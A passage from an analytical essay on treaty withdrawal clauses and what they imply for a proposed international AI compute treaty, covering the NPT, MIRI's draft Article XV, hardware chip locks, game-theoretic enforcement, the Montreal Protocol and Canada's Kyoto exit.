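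Withdrawal was a minor topic in the drafts. *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an anonymous and unverified comparison of the first two drafts, lists a two-paragraph section on Article X with no substantive changes from the first draft to the second. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists five themes for the fourth draft, and withdrawal is not among them. By that draft, Viet had also removed every reference to North Korea, the only state that has ever claimed to withdraw.

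NPT members have never settled whether North Korea left the treaty. Ford describes how North Korea's name plate stayed behind the chair's desk at their conferences, because displaying it would have implied that the country was still a party and discarding it would have implied that the exit was valid.

A rule penalizing withdrawal would need the consent of all 191 parties, including those that may want to leave. The record doesn't prove that most governments oppose such penalties. Disputes over Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026 blocked agreement, and any measure on withdrawal would have failed with the rest of the text.

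### Why some states object

The most organized opposition comes from the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries. According to Ford, who thinks its case is flawed, the bloc argues that the NPT allows some states to have nuclear weapons and forbids others, and that the nuclear powers have failed to disarm as they promised. Some members add that they agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely in exchange for disarmament. They argue that making exit harder would lock them into their side of a bargain that the nuclear powers have not kept. Supporters of penalties have often answered that they mean to deter only violators, but this has not persuaded the bloc.

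The veto strengthens the complaint because the five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. Each could block a penalty against itself or a friendly state, so the Council would penalize only states that have no veto and no permanent member protecting them.

At the 2026 conference, Iran's delegate complained that two nuclear-armed states had attacked his country, and called the refusal of the United States, Britain and France to disarm a "manifest violation" of their obligations. He was not speaking about Article X, but a government that holds this view will not want the United States to help decide whether its withdrawal threatens the peace. Iran also has an interest in easy exit, as Ford notes, because it has threatened to leave.

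Adding penalties for withdrawal after ratification also raises a problem of consent. States ratified a treaty whose exit clause requires only notice and reasons. If a later resolution subjects states that withdraw to permanent inspections and the loss of equipment, it imposes duties they never ratified. Even Ford, who favours penalties, finds it "anomalous" to change the terms afterwards.

Bunn and his co-authors partly answer this by pointing out that the Council had its powers from the start and every party knew its notice of withdrawal would go there. That justifies a response to a particular dangerous withdrawal. It is a weaker defence of Goldschmidt's broader rule, which would treat every withdrawal as a threat to the peace, because the treaty itself calls withdrawal a right.

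Ford makes one exception, for a hypothetical American ally, such as Estonia or South Korea, that faces invasion after its alliance has collapsed. He argues that it would be wrong to deny such a country the right to leave. An automatic penalty cannot allow for this exception unless somebody decides which emergencies are real, and the reformers wanted automatic penalties because the Council had failed to decide.

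### Writing the price in at the start

States negotiating a new treaty could avoid the problem of consent, because each would accept the consequences of leaving when it ratified. A compute treaty could require declared data centres to stay open to inspectors for some years after a withdrawal, or imported chips to go back to the supplier, whatever the state's reasons for leaving or record of compliance. These terms would apply even to a state that had complied with the treaty and left just before a limit was lowered.

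The NPT's history suggests that the best time to seek restrictions on withdrawal is when a treaty is first negotiated. In 1968 the two superpowers got their stricter withdrawal clause through the negotiations unchanged, over Brazil's objection, but later reformers could not persuade any review conference to adopt a penalty for withdrawal.

But the superpowers let each NPT member decide for itself whether to withdraw, a freedom they had wanted for themselves in the test ban five years earlier. An exit penalty would be no easier to enforce in a compute treaty if the states judging a withdrawal were also the most likely to leave, as the United States and China might be on the executive council that Scher and colleagues propose. Peacock and colleagues' finding on sanctions provisions suggests that a strict withdrawal clause might also deter states from joining. It is unclear whether the parties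 to a new agreement could include from the start the penalty that NPT members could not add later, if it had to apply to the United States and China, whose signatures matter most.

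## The case for removing the means before a state may leave

Sanctions penalize a state for leaving a treaty, but a government that wants a larger AI model badly enough may accept them. Some draft AI treaties therefore allow a state to withdraw whenever it judges that it must, but require it to give up the hardware it would need to exceed the limits before leaving.

The main text is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that an AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The treaty calls such a system artificial superintelligence (ASI) and would stop all work towards it. The drafters offer their text as an illustration and admit that they are not well versed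 in international law.

### What a departing state gives up

The withdrawal clause, Article XV, uses the supreme-interests formula of the nuclear treaties. A withdrawing state must give the treaty's agency twelve months' notice but, unlike under the NPT, does not have to state its reasons.

During those twelve months, the state must help the agency certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must either permanently disable all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or move them abroad, under control that the agency approves. A covered cluster is any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the examples of three eight-chip servers in one building and every supercomputer, so the state would lose machines used for science and industry as well as those used to train AI.

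Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents in monitored data centres, and the cap on training runs will fall tenfold in January. If the country stays in the treaty, it can still use those chips to run existing models and train smaller ones. If it leaves, it keeps only clusters of sixteen or fewer, so it would be worse off than under the lower cap, whenever it left. The rule would apply equally to an early exit by a country that had never breached the treaty.

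The requirement to remove the means would also apply to a state with a good reason to leave. A government that wanted to withdraw because a rival was cheating would have to disarm itself first. Nuclear treaties contain a supreme-interests clause so that a state in danger can arm, but Article XV frees a state from inspections and research rules without letting it build anything large. Helfer argues that exit clauses attract members by insuring them against a bad outcome, and Article XV provides very little of that insurance.

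The article gives the state twelve months and requires it to cooperate during that time, but does not make its release depend on the certificate. If the chips were still in place when the year ended, the state would remain in the treaty under Helfer's reading, because it had ignored the conditions for leaving. Under Joyner's, it would be out but would owe reparation. Drafters could settle this with one sentence providing that withdrawal takes effect only when the agency has certified the removal.

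### Force against a state that has left

A departed state would keep its engineers and could try to rebuild. Article XV therefore leaves it exposed to Article XII, which penalizes breakout by allowing any party to take "Protective Actions" against a member or non-member. The party needs credible evidence that the target is working towards ASI in violation of the treaty's limits, or is about to. The treaty's definitions presume that any unauthorized AI development beyond those limits aims at ASI, so a party would only have to show that the departed state was training an oversized model, whatever its purpose.

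Except in an emergency, a party must try milder measures first, such as trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force. It must keep the action proportionate and publish a statement that identifies the target and specifies when the action will stop. It may not annex territory or use the action to overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action, but a party does not need the Council's permission to begin.

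The drafters base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which they extend to pre-emptive action. Article 51 refers to self-defence after an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed how far it covers a strike beforehand. A state that had left the treaty would also no longer be bound by the promise not to retaliate.

The drafters cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons or had left the NPT. The drafters' example of action against a state that had left is North Korea, on which the Security Council imposed sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test. They cite no case of force against a state that had withdrawn from a treaty.

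### Two other drafts

The November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues, from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, has a nearly identical Article XV. They also published a version in July 2026, in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI. Miotti's 2023 draft has a much more conventional withdrawal clause.

| Draft | Notice period | Must the state give reasons? | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Who oversees the removal | Force after exit |
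|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Six months | Yes | No rule | Nobody | No provision |
| If Anyone Builds It | Twelve months | No | Removed from the country or permanently disabled | The treaty's agency | Allowed under Article XII |
| Scher and colleagues | Twelve months | No | Removed from the country or permanently disabled | A technical body and the members of the Executive Council | Allowed under Article XII |

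Under Miotti's draft, a state could leave after six months with every chip it owned. The other members would know where to look for its large concentrations of hardware, because it would have reported their locations while it was a member, but the draft would require nothing further of it.

The two MIRI texts differ mainly in who makes the decisions. In the book's draft, the Executive Council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority, so the other members could outvote a great power that was withdrawing. In the later agreement, the Council starts with only the United States and China, and according to MIRI's *Summary*, it acts by unanimous consensus.

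The Council approves where a departing state's chips go, and Article XV does not suspend the vote of a Council member that is leaving. If China gave notice, the United States would therefore need China's consent to the destination of China's own chips, and to any formal finding that China had broken the agreement. A smaller country would face both powers together, so the clause would be strongest against smaller countries, whose departure would matter least. If the United States or China left, the main remedy remaining would be for the other to take Protective Actions on its own.

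### Duties that continue after exit

The MIRI drafters say they could not readily find an existing withdrawal clause that goes as far as their removal rule. But states have accepted other duties that continue after they leave a treaty.

The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy projects, has a twenty-year survival clause. Italy's withdrawal took effect on 1 January 2016, but the oil company Rockhopper had invested there in 2014. *Case note*, by Ciarb, a professional body for arbitrators, explains that the clause protected this investment until 2036. Rockhopper could therefore bring a claim in 2017, after Italy refused it permission to produce oil from the Ombrina Mare field.

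In August 2022, a tribunal ordered Italy to pay Rockhopper €190 million plus interest. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Rockhopper v. Italy*, a review committee annulled the award in June 2025 because one arbitrator had failed to disclose an old criminal conviction, which a court had since quashed. The formal ground was that the tribunal had not been properly constituted, as *Insights from the Annulment for Improper Constitution of the Arbitral Tribunal* notes, so the annulment did not weaken the survival clause. Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025) reports that Rockhopper then took the dispute to a new tribunal, so Italy still faced a claim under the treaty more than nine years after leaving it.

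The treaty binds some states that never ratified it. Russia signed in 1994 and gave notice in August 2009 that it would not ratify. *Ending International Investment Agreements* explains that a state that ends provisional application this way remains bound by the treaty's investment protections for another twenty years.

These clauses have force because the treaty lets investors take a state to arbitration themselves. Rockhopper did not need a government to act for it, and it wanted money, which a tribunal can award years later. The parties to a compute treaty would want to keep a departed state from training a certain model, and compensation would be of little use to them once the state had the model.

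Nuclear inspections are a closer parallel because they control equipment. The older safeguards agreements that Goldschmidt wanted for departing states cover particular plants and materials, and continue after a state leaves the NPT. Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT, accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. The parties to a compute treaty could likewise sign a separate agreement for each large data centre that lasts as long as its chips are in use.

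Such an agreement can still fail in practice. North Korea accepted one in 1977 for its research reactor. Leaving the NPT did not cancel it, but by then North Korea had expelled the inspectors.

### If the state keeps its chips

A state determined to build a forbidden model could give notice and then refuse to hand anything over. But under Article XV, the refusal would be a breach committed while the state was still a party, and it could give the others grounds to suspend their own obligations.

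They could also establish the breach quickly. In both MIRI drafts, a party whose compliance is in question must respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the party must open the site within 24 hours. Under the book's majority rule, the Council could confirm a refusal within a few weeks, which would leave most of the year for a response. Under the later agreement, a departing Council member could block the inspection.

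However, Article XV sets no timetable within the twelve months. A state could promise to cooperate, give up its oldest chips and keep the best until the final weeks. A requirement to remove, say, half the capacity in the first three months would expose a refusal much sooner.

Once the other parties had established that a state had refused, they would still have to use sanctions or force to get the chips out. The drafters concede that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to create, and that UN resolutions and sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. They reply that a state would at least know in advance that leaving meant giving up its AI infrastructure, and that cooperating would lower its risk of attack. They also want military action to remain available as a last resort against governments that mistakenly expect to benefit from ASI. The clause's strength therefore depends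 on the other parties' willingness to carry out that threat.

### Jointly held keys

Chips that needed other countries' approval to run would reduce reliance on force, because the other parties could disable them without entering the country. In their notes, the MIRI drafters describe several such measures, which they left out of their texts to keep the deterrents minimal. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. Governments could require all new AI chips to have locks that need regular approval from several countries. States could also put their main data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the treaty. This option needs no new technology, but it would give the host country power over machines that the owner may consider vital.

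The lock works through digital signatures. Each chip needs a signed licence to run, and it uses a built-in public key to check that the licence was signed with the matching private key. The licence permits a set amount of computation, and the chip stops when it has used that amount. If several governments must all sign each licence, any one of them can halt the chips by declining to sign. If a majority is enough, no single government can halt them, but a group of rivals can.

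Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design that would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would control circuitry that the chip needs to work, so an attacker could not unlock the chip by defeating just one block. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose such licences in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), but warn that someone might forge them.

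A narrower version would apply only to large training runs. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes multiparty control, under which the chips for such a run would start working only after every party had approved the workload. A departing state could keep using its chips for ordinary purposes but could not train a larger model on them.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes storing the treaty's rules in hardware. A tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip would enforce a limit on training runs and accept a new rule only if all or most of the parties had signed it. If a state announced its withdrawal, its chips would still enforce the limit. A state that could make its own chips could still leave by producing ones without the extra processor, but this would happen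 gradually, giving the other parties time to react.

If this design requires every party to sign each reduction in the cap, a state that dislikes the next reduction can block it by refusing to sign, without leaving the treaty. The parties could avoid this by loading the whole schedule of reductions at the start, so that the cap falls without further consent. But they would then be relying on an uncertain forecast of algorithmic progress.

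As of April 2026 this technology was far from ready. Ansari rates multiparty control of training runs as speculative, the lowest of four grades, because nobody has built a prototype. Off-switches inside chips rank one grade higher, as technically plausible but still in need of research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need eighteen months to four years to develop built-in controls and another four years to deploy them widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. Meanwhile, manufacturers would keep selling chips without them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more hopeful about one version of the separate processor. They thought engineers could design and test it in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

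Proposals are well ahead of the engineering. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four include kill switches and three include expiring licences. The paper also notes that once chips are in a few monitored facilities, the operator can cut the power to a whole site. That is reliable while the host government cooperates, but a withdrawing state would probably control the operator.

Security is another difficulty, because the departing state would physically hold the chips and have a year's notice in which to attack the locks. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could secretly find a flaw, unlock its own chips and then refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw. It would then be the only state not bound by the rules. They accept that this possibility alone might make the scheme unacceptable to important governments.

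States would also suspect one another of building in secret weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each supply a security processor for every device, and that the device lock if the two processors disagree. This might reassure a government that its rival had not tampered with the design. It would not address Ansari's political objection that many states will refuse to give anyone the power to switch off their chips remotely. A government might fear that its rival would use that power in a dispute over trade or territory.

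### Whether a major power would sign

The same fear could keep a major power from accepting Article XV even without any switches. It would have to promise to dismantle its AI industry under foreign supervision if it ever decided to withdraw. The leading country would give up the most, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the costs of their agreement. They also acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about ASI to agree to a halt.

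They answer that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade governments, once leaders understand the danger. They would also reach the agreement in stages, starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information. MIRI adds that political will can appear suddenly, such as after an alarming near miss.

This explains how a state might sign, but it helps less with a state that later wants to leave. A government that believes ASI would kill everyone has little reason to withdraw. The withdrawal clause matters most when a later government no longer believes this, or believes that a rival is about to break the treaty and gain a decisive advantage. The fear that made the terms acceptable is gone in the first case, and in the second it has become a reason to keep the chips.

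Another objection is that the agreement is too lenient because it leaves AI chips in use. A state that defied it would already have the hardware and might build ASI before the others could stop it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the parties dismantled the chips and their supply chain at the outset, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. The parties would also not have to trust a departing state to give up its chips, but every member would lose the use of them from the first day. Scher and colleagues chose not to propose dismantling the chips because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI systems, and they are optimistic that inspections and a readiness to enforce the rules will be enough.

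## The case that no clause will hold a major power

Exit penalties and removal rules both depend on other states to enforce them. Sceptics doubt that those states will do so when a major power is leaving. In their view, a treaty lasts while each party gains from it. Once a major power stops gaining, the withdrawal clause may affect when it leaves but little else.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

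No police force can make a sovereign state keep its promises. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett (2005) therefore argues that a treaty must be *self-enforcing*. Each party must do better by staying and complying than by leaving or cheating, given how the others will respond. The parties as a group must also be willing to carry out that response, and they must regard the arrangement as fair.

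In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Barrett treats leaving a treaty as a bigger problem than cheating on it. Barrett points out that rules against cheating achieve little unless something also deters lawful departure. The worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had never joined, so if the parties can credibly punish that, they can easily punish any lesser violation.

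Punishing a state for leaving a treaty usually hurts the punishers too. Suppose a state would gain 20 by leaving a compute treaty, and the others could respond by cutting off trade. The leaver would lose 30, but the others would lose 15 and gain only 5. Once the state has left, they are better off doing nothing. The state can work this out in advance, so the threat does not deter it. When a state has more to gain by leaving, deterring it takes a harsher penalty, which hurts the punishers more and is harder to believe. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would be worth the most.

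Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, members could suspend a state from trading emission permits if it missed its target. But Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that suspending a large seller would raise the permit price for every buyer, and suspending a large buyer would lower it for every seller. Some members would therefore have a reason to oppose the penalty in either case.

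Barrett also describes a threatened penalty that did change a major power's policy. The United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to begin. According to Barrett, the United States never considered leaving the WTO during the dispute, because the remaining members could then have denied it their low tariffs.

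His theory also gives more reason for hope about small groups. Two patient states that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain full cooperation, but three or more may not be able to. A compute treaty that depended mainly on the United States and China would come close to the two-state case. However, the two-state result assumes that the injured state can still retaliate later, and it might never get the chance if breakout gave the other side a lasting advantage within months.

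### When inspection is a threat

Even a state that wants to comply may have trouble proving it safely. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to give inspectors enough access to prove compliance because the same access would reveal things that would help an enemy. Without that access, rivals still fear secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why they spend heavily on weapons when both could save money by agreeing to stop.

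In their model, one state can arm and another watches it. Arming costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watcher detects the attempt with probability *τ*. An agreement without inspectors is possible only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race, *G* is how much better off the first state would be if it were armed than if it were caught and punished, and *δ* discounts the future. The left side is the reward for compliance that a state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If we ignore the discount and set *λ* to 0.2, *S* to 10, *G* to 40 and *k* to 1, the expected gain is 7, so the watcher must detect at least 62.5% of failed attempts.

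If spies and satellites can do that, the agreement needs no inspectors. If they cannot, the first state has to open its sites, and the second condition is that the other state must not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. When the first condition requires more access than the second allows, no agreement is possible.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so inspecting it would have exposed his security arrangements. In the early 1980s, American officials proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for what became the INF Treaty, then decided that the United States could not safely accept them either. A deal became possible after they devised a narrower system, which included a sensor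 that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman's cases, which also include the naval treaties between the world wars, cover arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests that the inspection problem is common, though it does not mean the problem caused 40% of the spending.

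A compute cap would be partly easy to monitor, because large data centres are about as difficult to hide as battleships. It is harder to observe what the chips inside are doing, and an inspector who got close enough to check might also see military work or the design of a valuable model.

The problem would get worse as the cap fell. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be more intrusive when capabilities are smaller and more widely scattered. If the limit on unmonitored clusters dropped from sixteen chips to two, inspectors would have to search laboratories and offices as well as data centres. Each reduction could then give a state two reasons to leave, the lower limit and the closer inspection.

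The model even includes something like withdrawal, in which a state openly shuts out the inspectors and then starts to arm. The state gives up secrecy and faces an immediate response, but it denies its rival the chance to attack while inspectors still have access.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying. But both sides would have to believe that neither had infiltrated the inspectors, and the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. Better satellites would also help, as would greater openness in both societies, though such openness is unlikely in an agreement with China.

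### Whether the rules would bind both sides equally

Some American critics go further and argue that China would not need to leave an AI treaty, because it could stay and cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank. They say that American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that China ignored it. They add that China is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain from slowing everyone down. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access.

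A later paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is reluctant to act on an opponent's violations and keeps observing agreements long after the opponent has stopped. If so, an easy exit would be worth less to the United States than the treaty's text suggests. But Washington did leave the ABM Treaty in 2002, when it wanted missile defences.

Dodge and Hochberg make a stronger case about the difference between the two political systems than about China's intentions. They assert that China plans to cheat, mainly on the basis of its record on trade agreements and the conduct of Germany and the Soviet Union under earlier treaties. Their case against verification also conflicts with their remedy. They say neither inspections nor ceilings can work for computing time, models or engineers, yet they rely on governments to track chips closely enough to keep them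 out of China. A government that could do that could also count many of the chips in a declared data centre, although counting them would not show how they were used.

### What the Montreal Protocol did

Barrett, who shares this scepticism, concludes that membership should bring benefits that a state loses by leaving. His main example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

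The Montreal Protocol's withdrawal clause is lenient. Under UNEP's *Article 19*, a party that has been subject to the first limits for four years may leave on one year's notice without giving a reason. The pressure to stay comes from the rules on trade with non-parties in UNEP's *Article 4*.

| Trade with non-parties | Rule |
|---|---|
| Imports of the first group of controlled chemicals | Ban from 1 January 1990 |
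| Exports of the same chemicals | Ban from 1 January 1993 |
| Imports of products containing them | Ban on products in a list due by 1992, except for parties that objected |
| Imports of products made with them but not containing them | Parties to decide by 1994 whether a ban was feasible |
| Equipment and technology for making them | Parties to discourage exports of technology and give no new subsidies, credits or insurance |

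Experts judged the ban on products made with the chemicals unworkable, and the parties never adopted it. Later amendments extended the main bans to other substances.

Two further provisions would suit a compute treaty whose cap falls. The parties may exempt a non-party they find in full compliance, so a state that left but kept to the limits could continue to trade if the others agreed. The trade ban therefore penalizes leaving by default, but the parties can choose to apply it only to states that leave and then exceed the limits. The article also counts a state as a non-party for any substance whose limits it has not accepted, so a member that refuses the next round of restrictions loses some of the benefits of membership.

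The threat was credible because the parties had their own reasons to carry it out. If they alone had cut CFCs, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty. A trade ban reduced that shift, which Barrett calls *trade leakage*, protecting both the ozone layer and the parties' industries. He believed the ban might break world trade rules, but by 1999 no country had complained.

Barrett says the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions, but India's case suggests that the pressure may have been more than a threat. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India was planning to expand CFC production and at first resisted joining, while each new member shrank the market for those outside. India joined in 1992, two years after the import ban was due to begin. The trade rules were not the only incentive to join, since by July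 2007 richer countries had paid $2.27 billion into a fund that covers poorer members' costs.

The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations, so no withdrawal is in force. Some countries joined late. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* dates Andorra's accession to 2009. But members stayed while the limits tightened. They had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times by 1998, and in 2007 they agreed to phase out another group of chemicals faster. When Russia threatened not to comply, the others hinted at trade restrictions, and Barrett reports that the hint worked.

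Conditions for limiting CFCs were unusually favourable, as Barrett acknowledges. Substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the substitutes. No government expected CFCs to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals, but a state that left a compute treaty might expect a larger AI model to do so.

### A coalition that controls the chips

The closest counterpart for AI would be a coalition that supplied chips, chip fabrication and cloud computing only to its members. MIRI describes one in a post about states that stay outside the agreement MIRI proposes. Members would get supervised use of the coalition's computers for beneficial purposes, and poorer members would also get technical help. Non-members would get no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and the coalition could ban imports of their AI services.

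The supply chain is narrow enough to make this plausible. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits. Three Korean and American companies dominate the supply of the fast memory the chips use. MIRI expects the chips that non-members already have to wear out or become obsolete.

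A threat to deny chips to a state that left would be credible for much the same reason as the CFC ban. The coalition would lose sales, but selling would help the state build the model that members had agreed not to build. But individual firms and smugglers would still profit from selling. Dodge and Hochberg report that Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers thought to contain restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

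Denying new chips to a country that already has a large stock would have little effect in the short term. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. A country with 100,000 of them could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about twelve days at full speed, or roughly a month at more realistic rates, and would not need new chips until well after that.

A state that makes its own chips would have still less to fear, so the threat to China depends on how quickly its industry catches up. MIRI says only that progress is slow and gives no production figures. Dodge and Hochberg, writing in July 2026, cite estimates that the "half-life" of Western control over the supply chain is five to ten years. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this claim, so the claim deserves some caution. Taken literally, a half-life of that length means that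 Western leverage would fall to between a quarter and a half of its present level in ten years. Each year, as the cap fell and that leverage shrank, China would have more to gain from leaving and less to lose.

The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so threatening to withhold chips that China cannot buy anyway would add nothing. To make leaving a loss for China, the coalition would first have to supply computing power that China wanted. If it shipped chips, China could build up a stock and then leave. If it offered cloud access instead, it could end that access the day China left, but China would have to run important work on computers in other countries. Dodge and Hochberg would oppose either offer.

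MIRI also assumes that the United States and China are both members. Together with their allies, they could make it almost impossible for a country that never joined to produce the most advanced chips, but this does not address the case where one of the founders leaves. In theory, the United States would be vulnerable too, since its chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan, machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea. But those governments would have to cut off an ally they rely on for their defence, and their own companies would lose their largest customers.

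## Whether states leave just before a limit tightens

The worry that states will leave early has so far rested on reasoning about their incentives, which the record of actual withdrawals can test. The best evidence would be a state that chose its withdrawal date in order to leave before a stricter limit, deadline or penalty took effect.

| Exit | Notice | Release | What was coming |
|---|---|---|---|
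| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 | No reduction, but the first date on which the treaty could end |
| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | 15 December 2011 | 15 December 2012 | End of the five-year target period on 31 December 2012 |
| United States, Paris Agreement | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | No binding limit |
| Angola, OPEC | 21 December 2023 | 1 January 2024 | A lower oil quota from 1 January 2024 |
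| United States, Paris Agreement again | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | No binding limit |
| United Arab Emirates, OPEC | 28 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | No announced reduction |

Only Canada's and Angola's were clearly early exits.

### Canada and the end of the first Kyoto period

The Kyoto Protocol required Canada to keep its greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012 at an average of 6% below their 1990 level, which came to 2,792 million tonnes over the five years. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act* (2012), an audit required by Canadian law, projected that Canada would exceed this limit by 805 million tonnes, or 29%. The government had stopped trying to meet the target some time before the audit. Its estimate of the emissions its measures would save over the period fell from 282 million tonnes in 2007 to 27 million by 2011.

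UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the draft the parties adopted at their first meeting, set out the consequences for a country over its target. The country would lose 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period. It would also have to submit a plan for getting back on course, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. For Canada, the deduction would have been 1.3 × 805 million tonnes, or about 1,047 million tonnes, nearly two years' worth of its allowance.

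Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced on 12 December 2011 that the country would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. The depositary notification, United Nations' *Canada* (2011), dates the formal notice to 15 December 2011 and the withdrawal to 15 December 2012, after the one year's notice that the protocol required. If Canada had waited until the new year to give notice, it would still have been a party when the target period ended on 31 December 2012.

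Those sixteen days mattered because the target was a five-year total, so Canada could not be found to have broken it until the five years were over. A state that withdraws remains liable for its earlier breaches, but Canada left before it could have breached its emissions target. UNFCCC's *Canada’s withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014), a note by the climate convention's secretariat, quotes a legal briefing with much the same conclusion, that Kyoto's enforcement branch could not assess a state that was no longer a party when the period ended.

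In early 2012, one branch of the Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee wrote to Canada about its likely failure to stay within its emissions limit. Canada's negotiator replied that the country would "no longer be a Party to the Kyoto Protocol when compliance is assessed" and that he saw little value in discussing the matter further. The committee's enforcement branch took up the question in July 2013 but could not agree that it fell within the branch's mandate.

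Kent gave different reasons in public. In a statement printed in *Canada out of Kyoto*, in Maclean's, he said that Kyoto now covered less than 13% of global emissions, that it left out the United States and China, and that meeting the target would mean taking every vehicle in Canada off the road or something equally drastic. He said the alternative was to send $14 billion abroad, or $1,600 per family. These are objections to Kyoto itself, some of them years old by then, and they do not explain why Canada gave notice that December. Kent himself said that the decision "formalizes what we've said since 2006".

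The $14 billion, which Maclean's calls a penalty, looks like the price of complying by buying permits. The compliance rules contain no fines, but they let a country over its target buy other countries' unused permits, even for some months after the period ended. Kent also spoke of a transfer to other countries, which fits a purchase. Spread over the whole overshoot, the figure comes to about $17 a tonne.

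The make-up rule was also weaker than the factor of 1.3 suggests, because the deduction came out of a country's *next* allowance. Canada had announced in 2010 that it would accept no new Kyoto target, according to Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011), so it would have had no second allowance to deduct from. Japan and Russia also refused new targets but remained parties, and Canada could probably have escaped the deduction in the same way. By leaving, it avoided a formal finding against it, a compliance plan, and a domestic argument about buying permits.

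This makes Canada poor evidence about how states respond to harsh penalties but fairly good evidence about timing, since its government chose its withdrawal date to avoid embarrassment. A government that expected to lose its AI industry because of a lower cap would have far more reason to time its withdrawal carefully.

After withdrawing from Kyoto, Canada stayed in the 1992 framework convention. It continued to file emissions inventories, without the extra information that Kyoto required, and kept a separate pledge to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. UN News' *Canada’s withdrawal from Kyoto Protocol regrettable* reported that Christiana Figueres, then the UN's climate chief, said she was surprised by the timing of the withdrawal. The United Nations lists 192 parties to Kyoto, and no other country has withdrawn.

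### Oil quotas

OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, is a natural place to look for early exits because it often resets its members' production quotas and some members always want higher ones. It now sets quotas jointly with Russia and other producers in a larger group called OPEC+.

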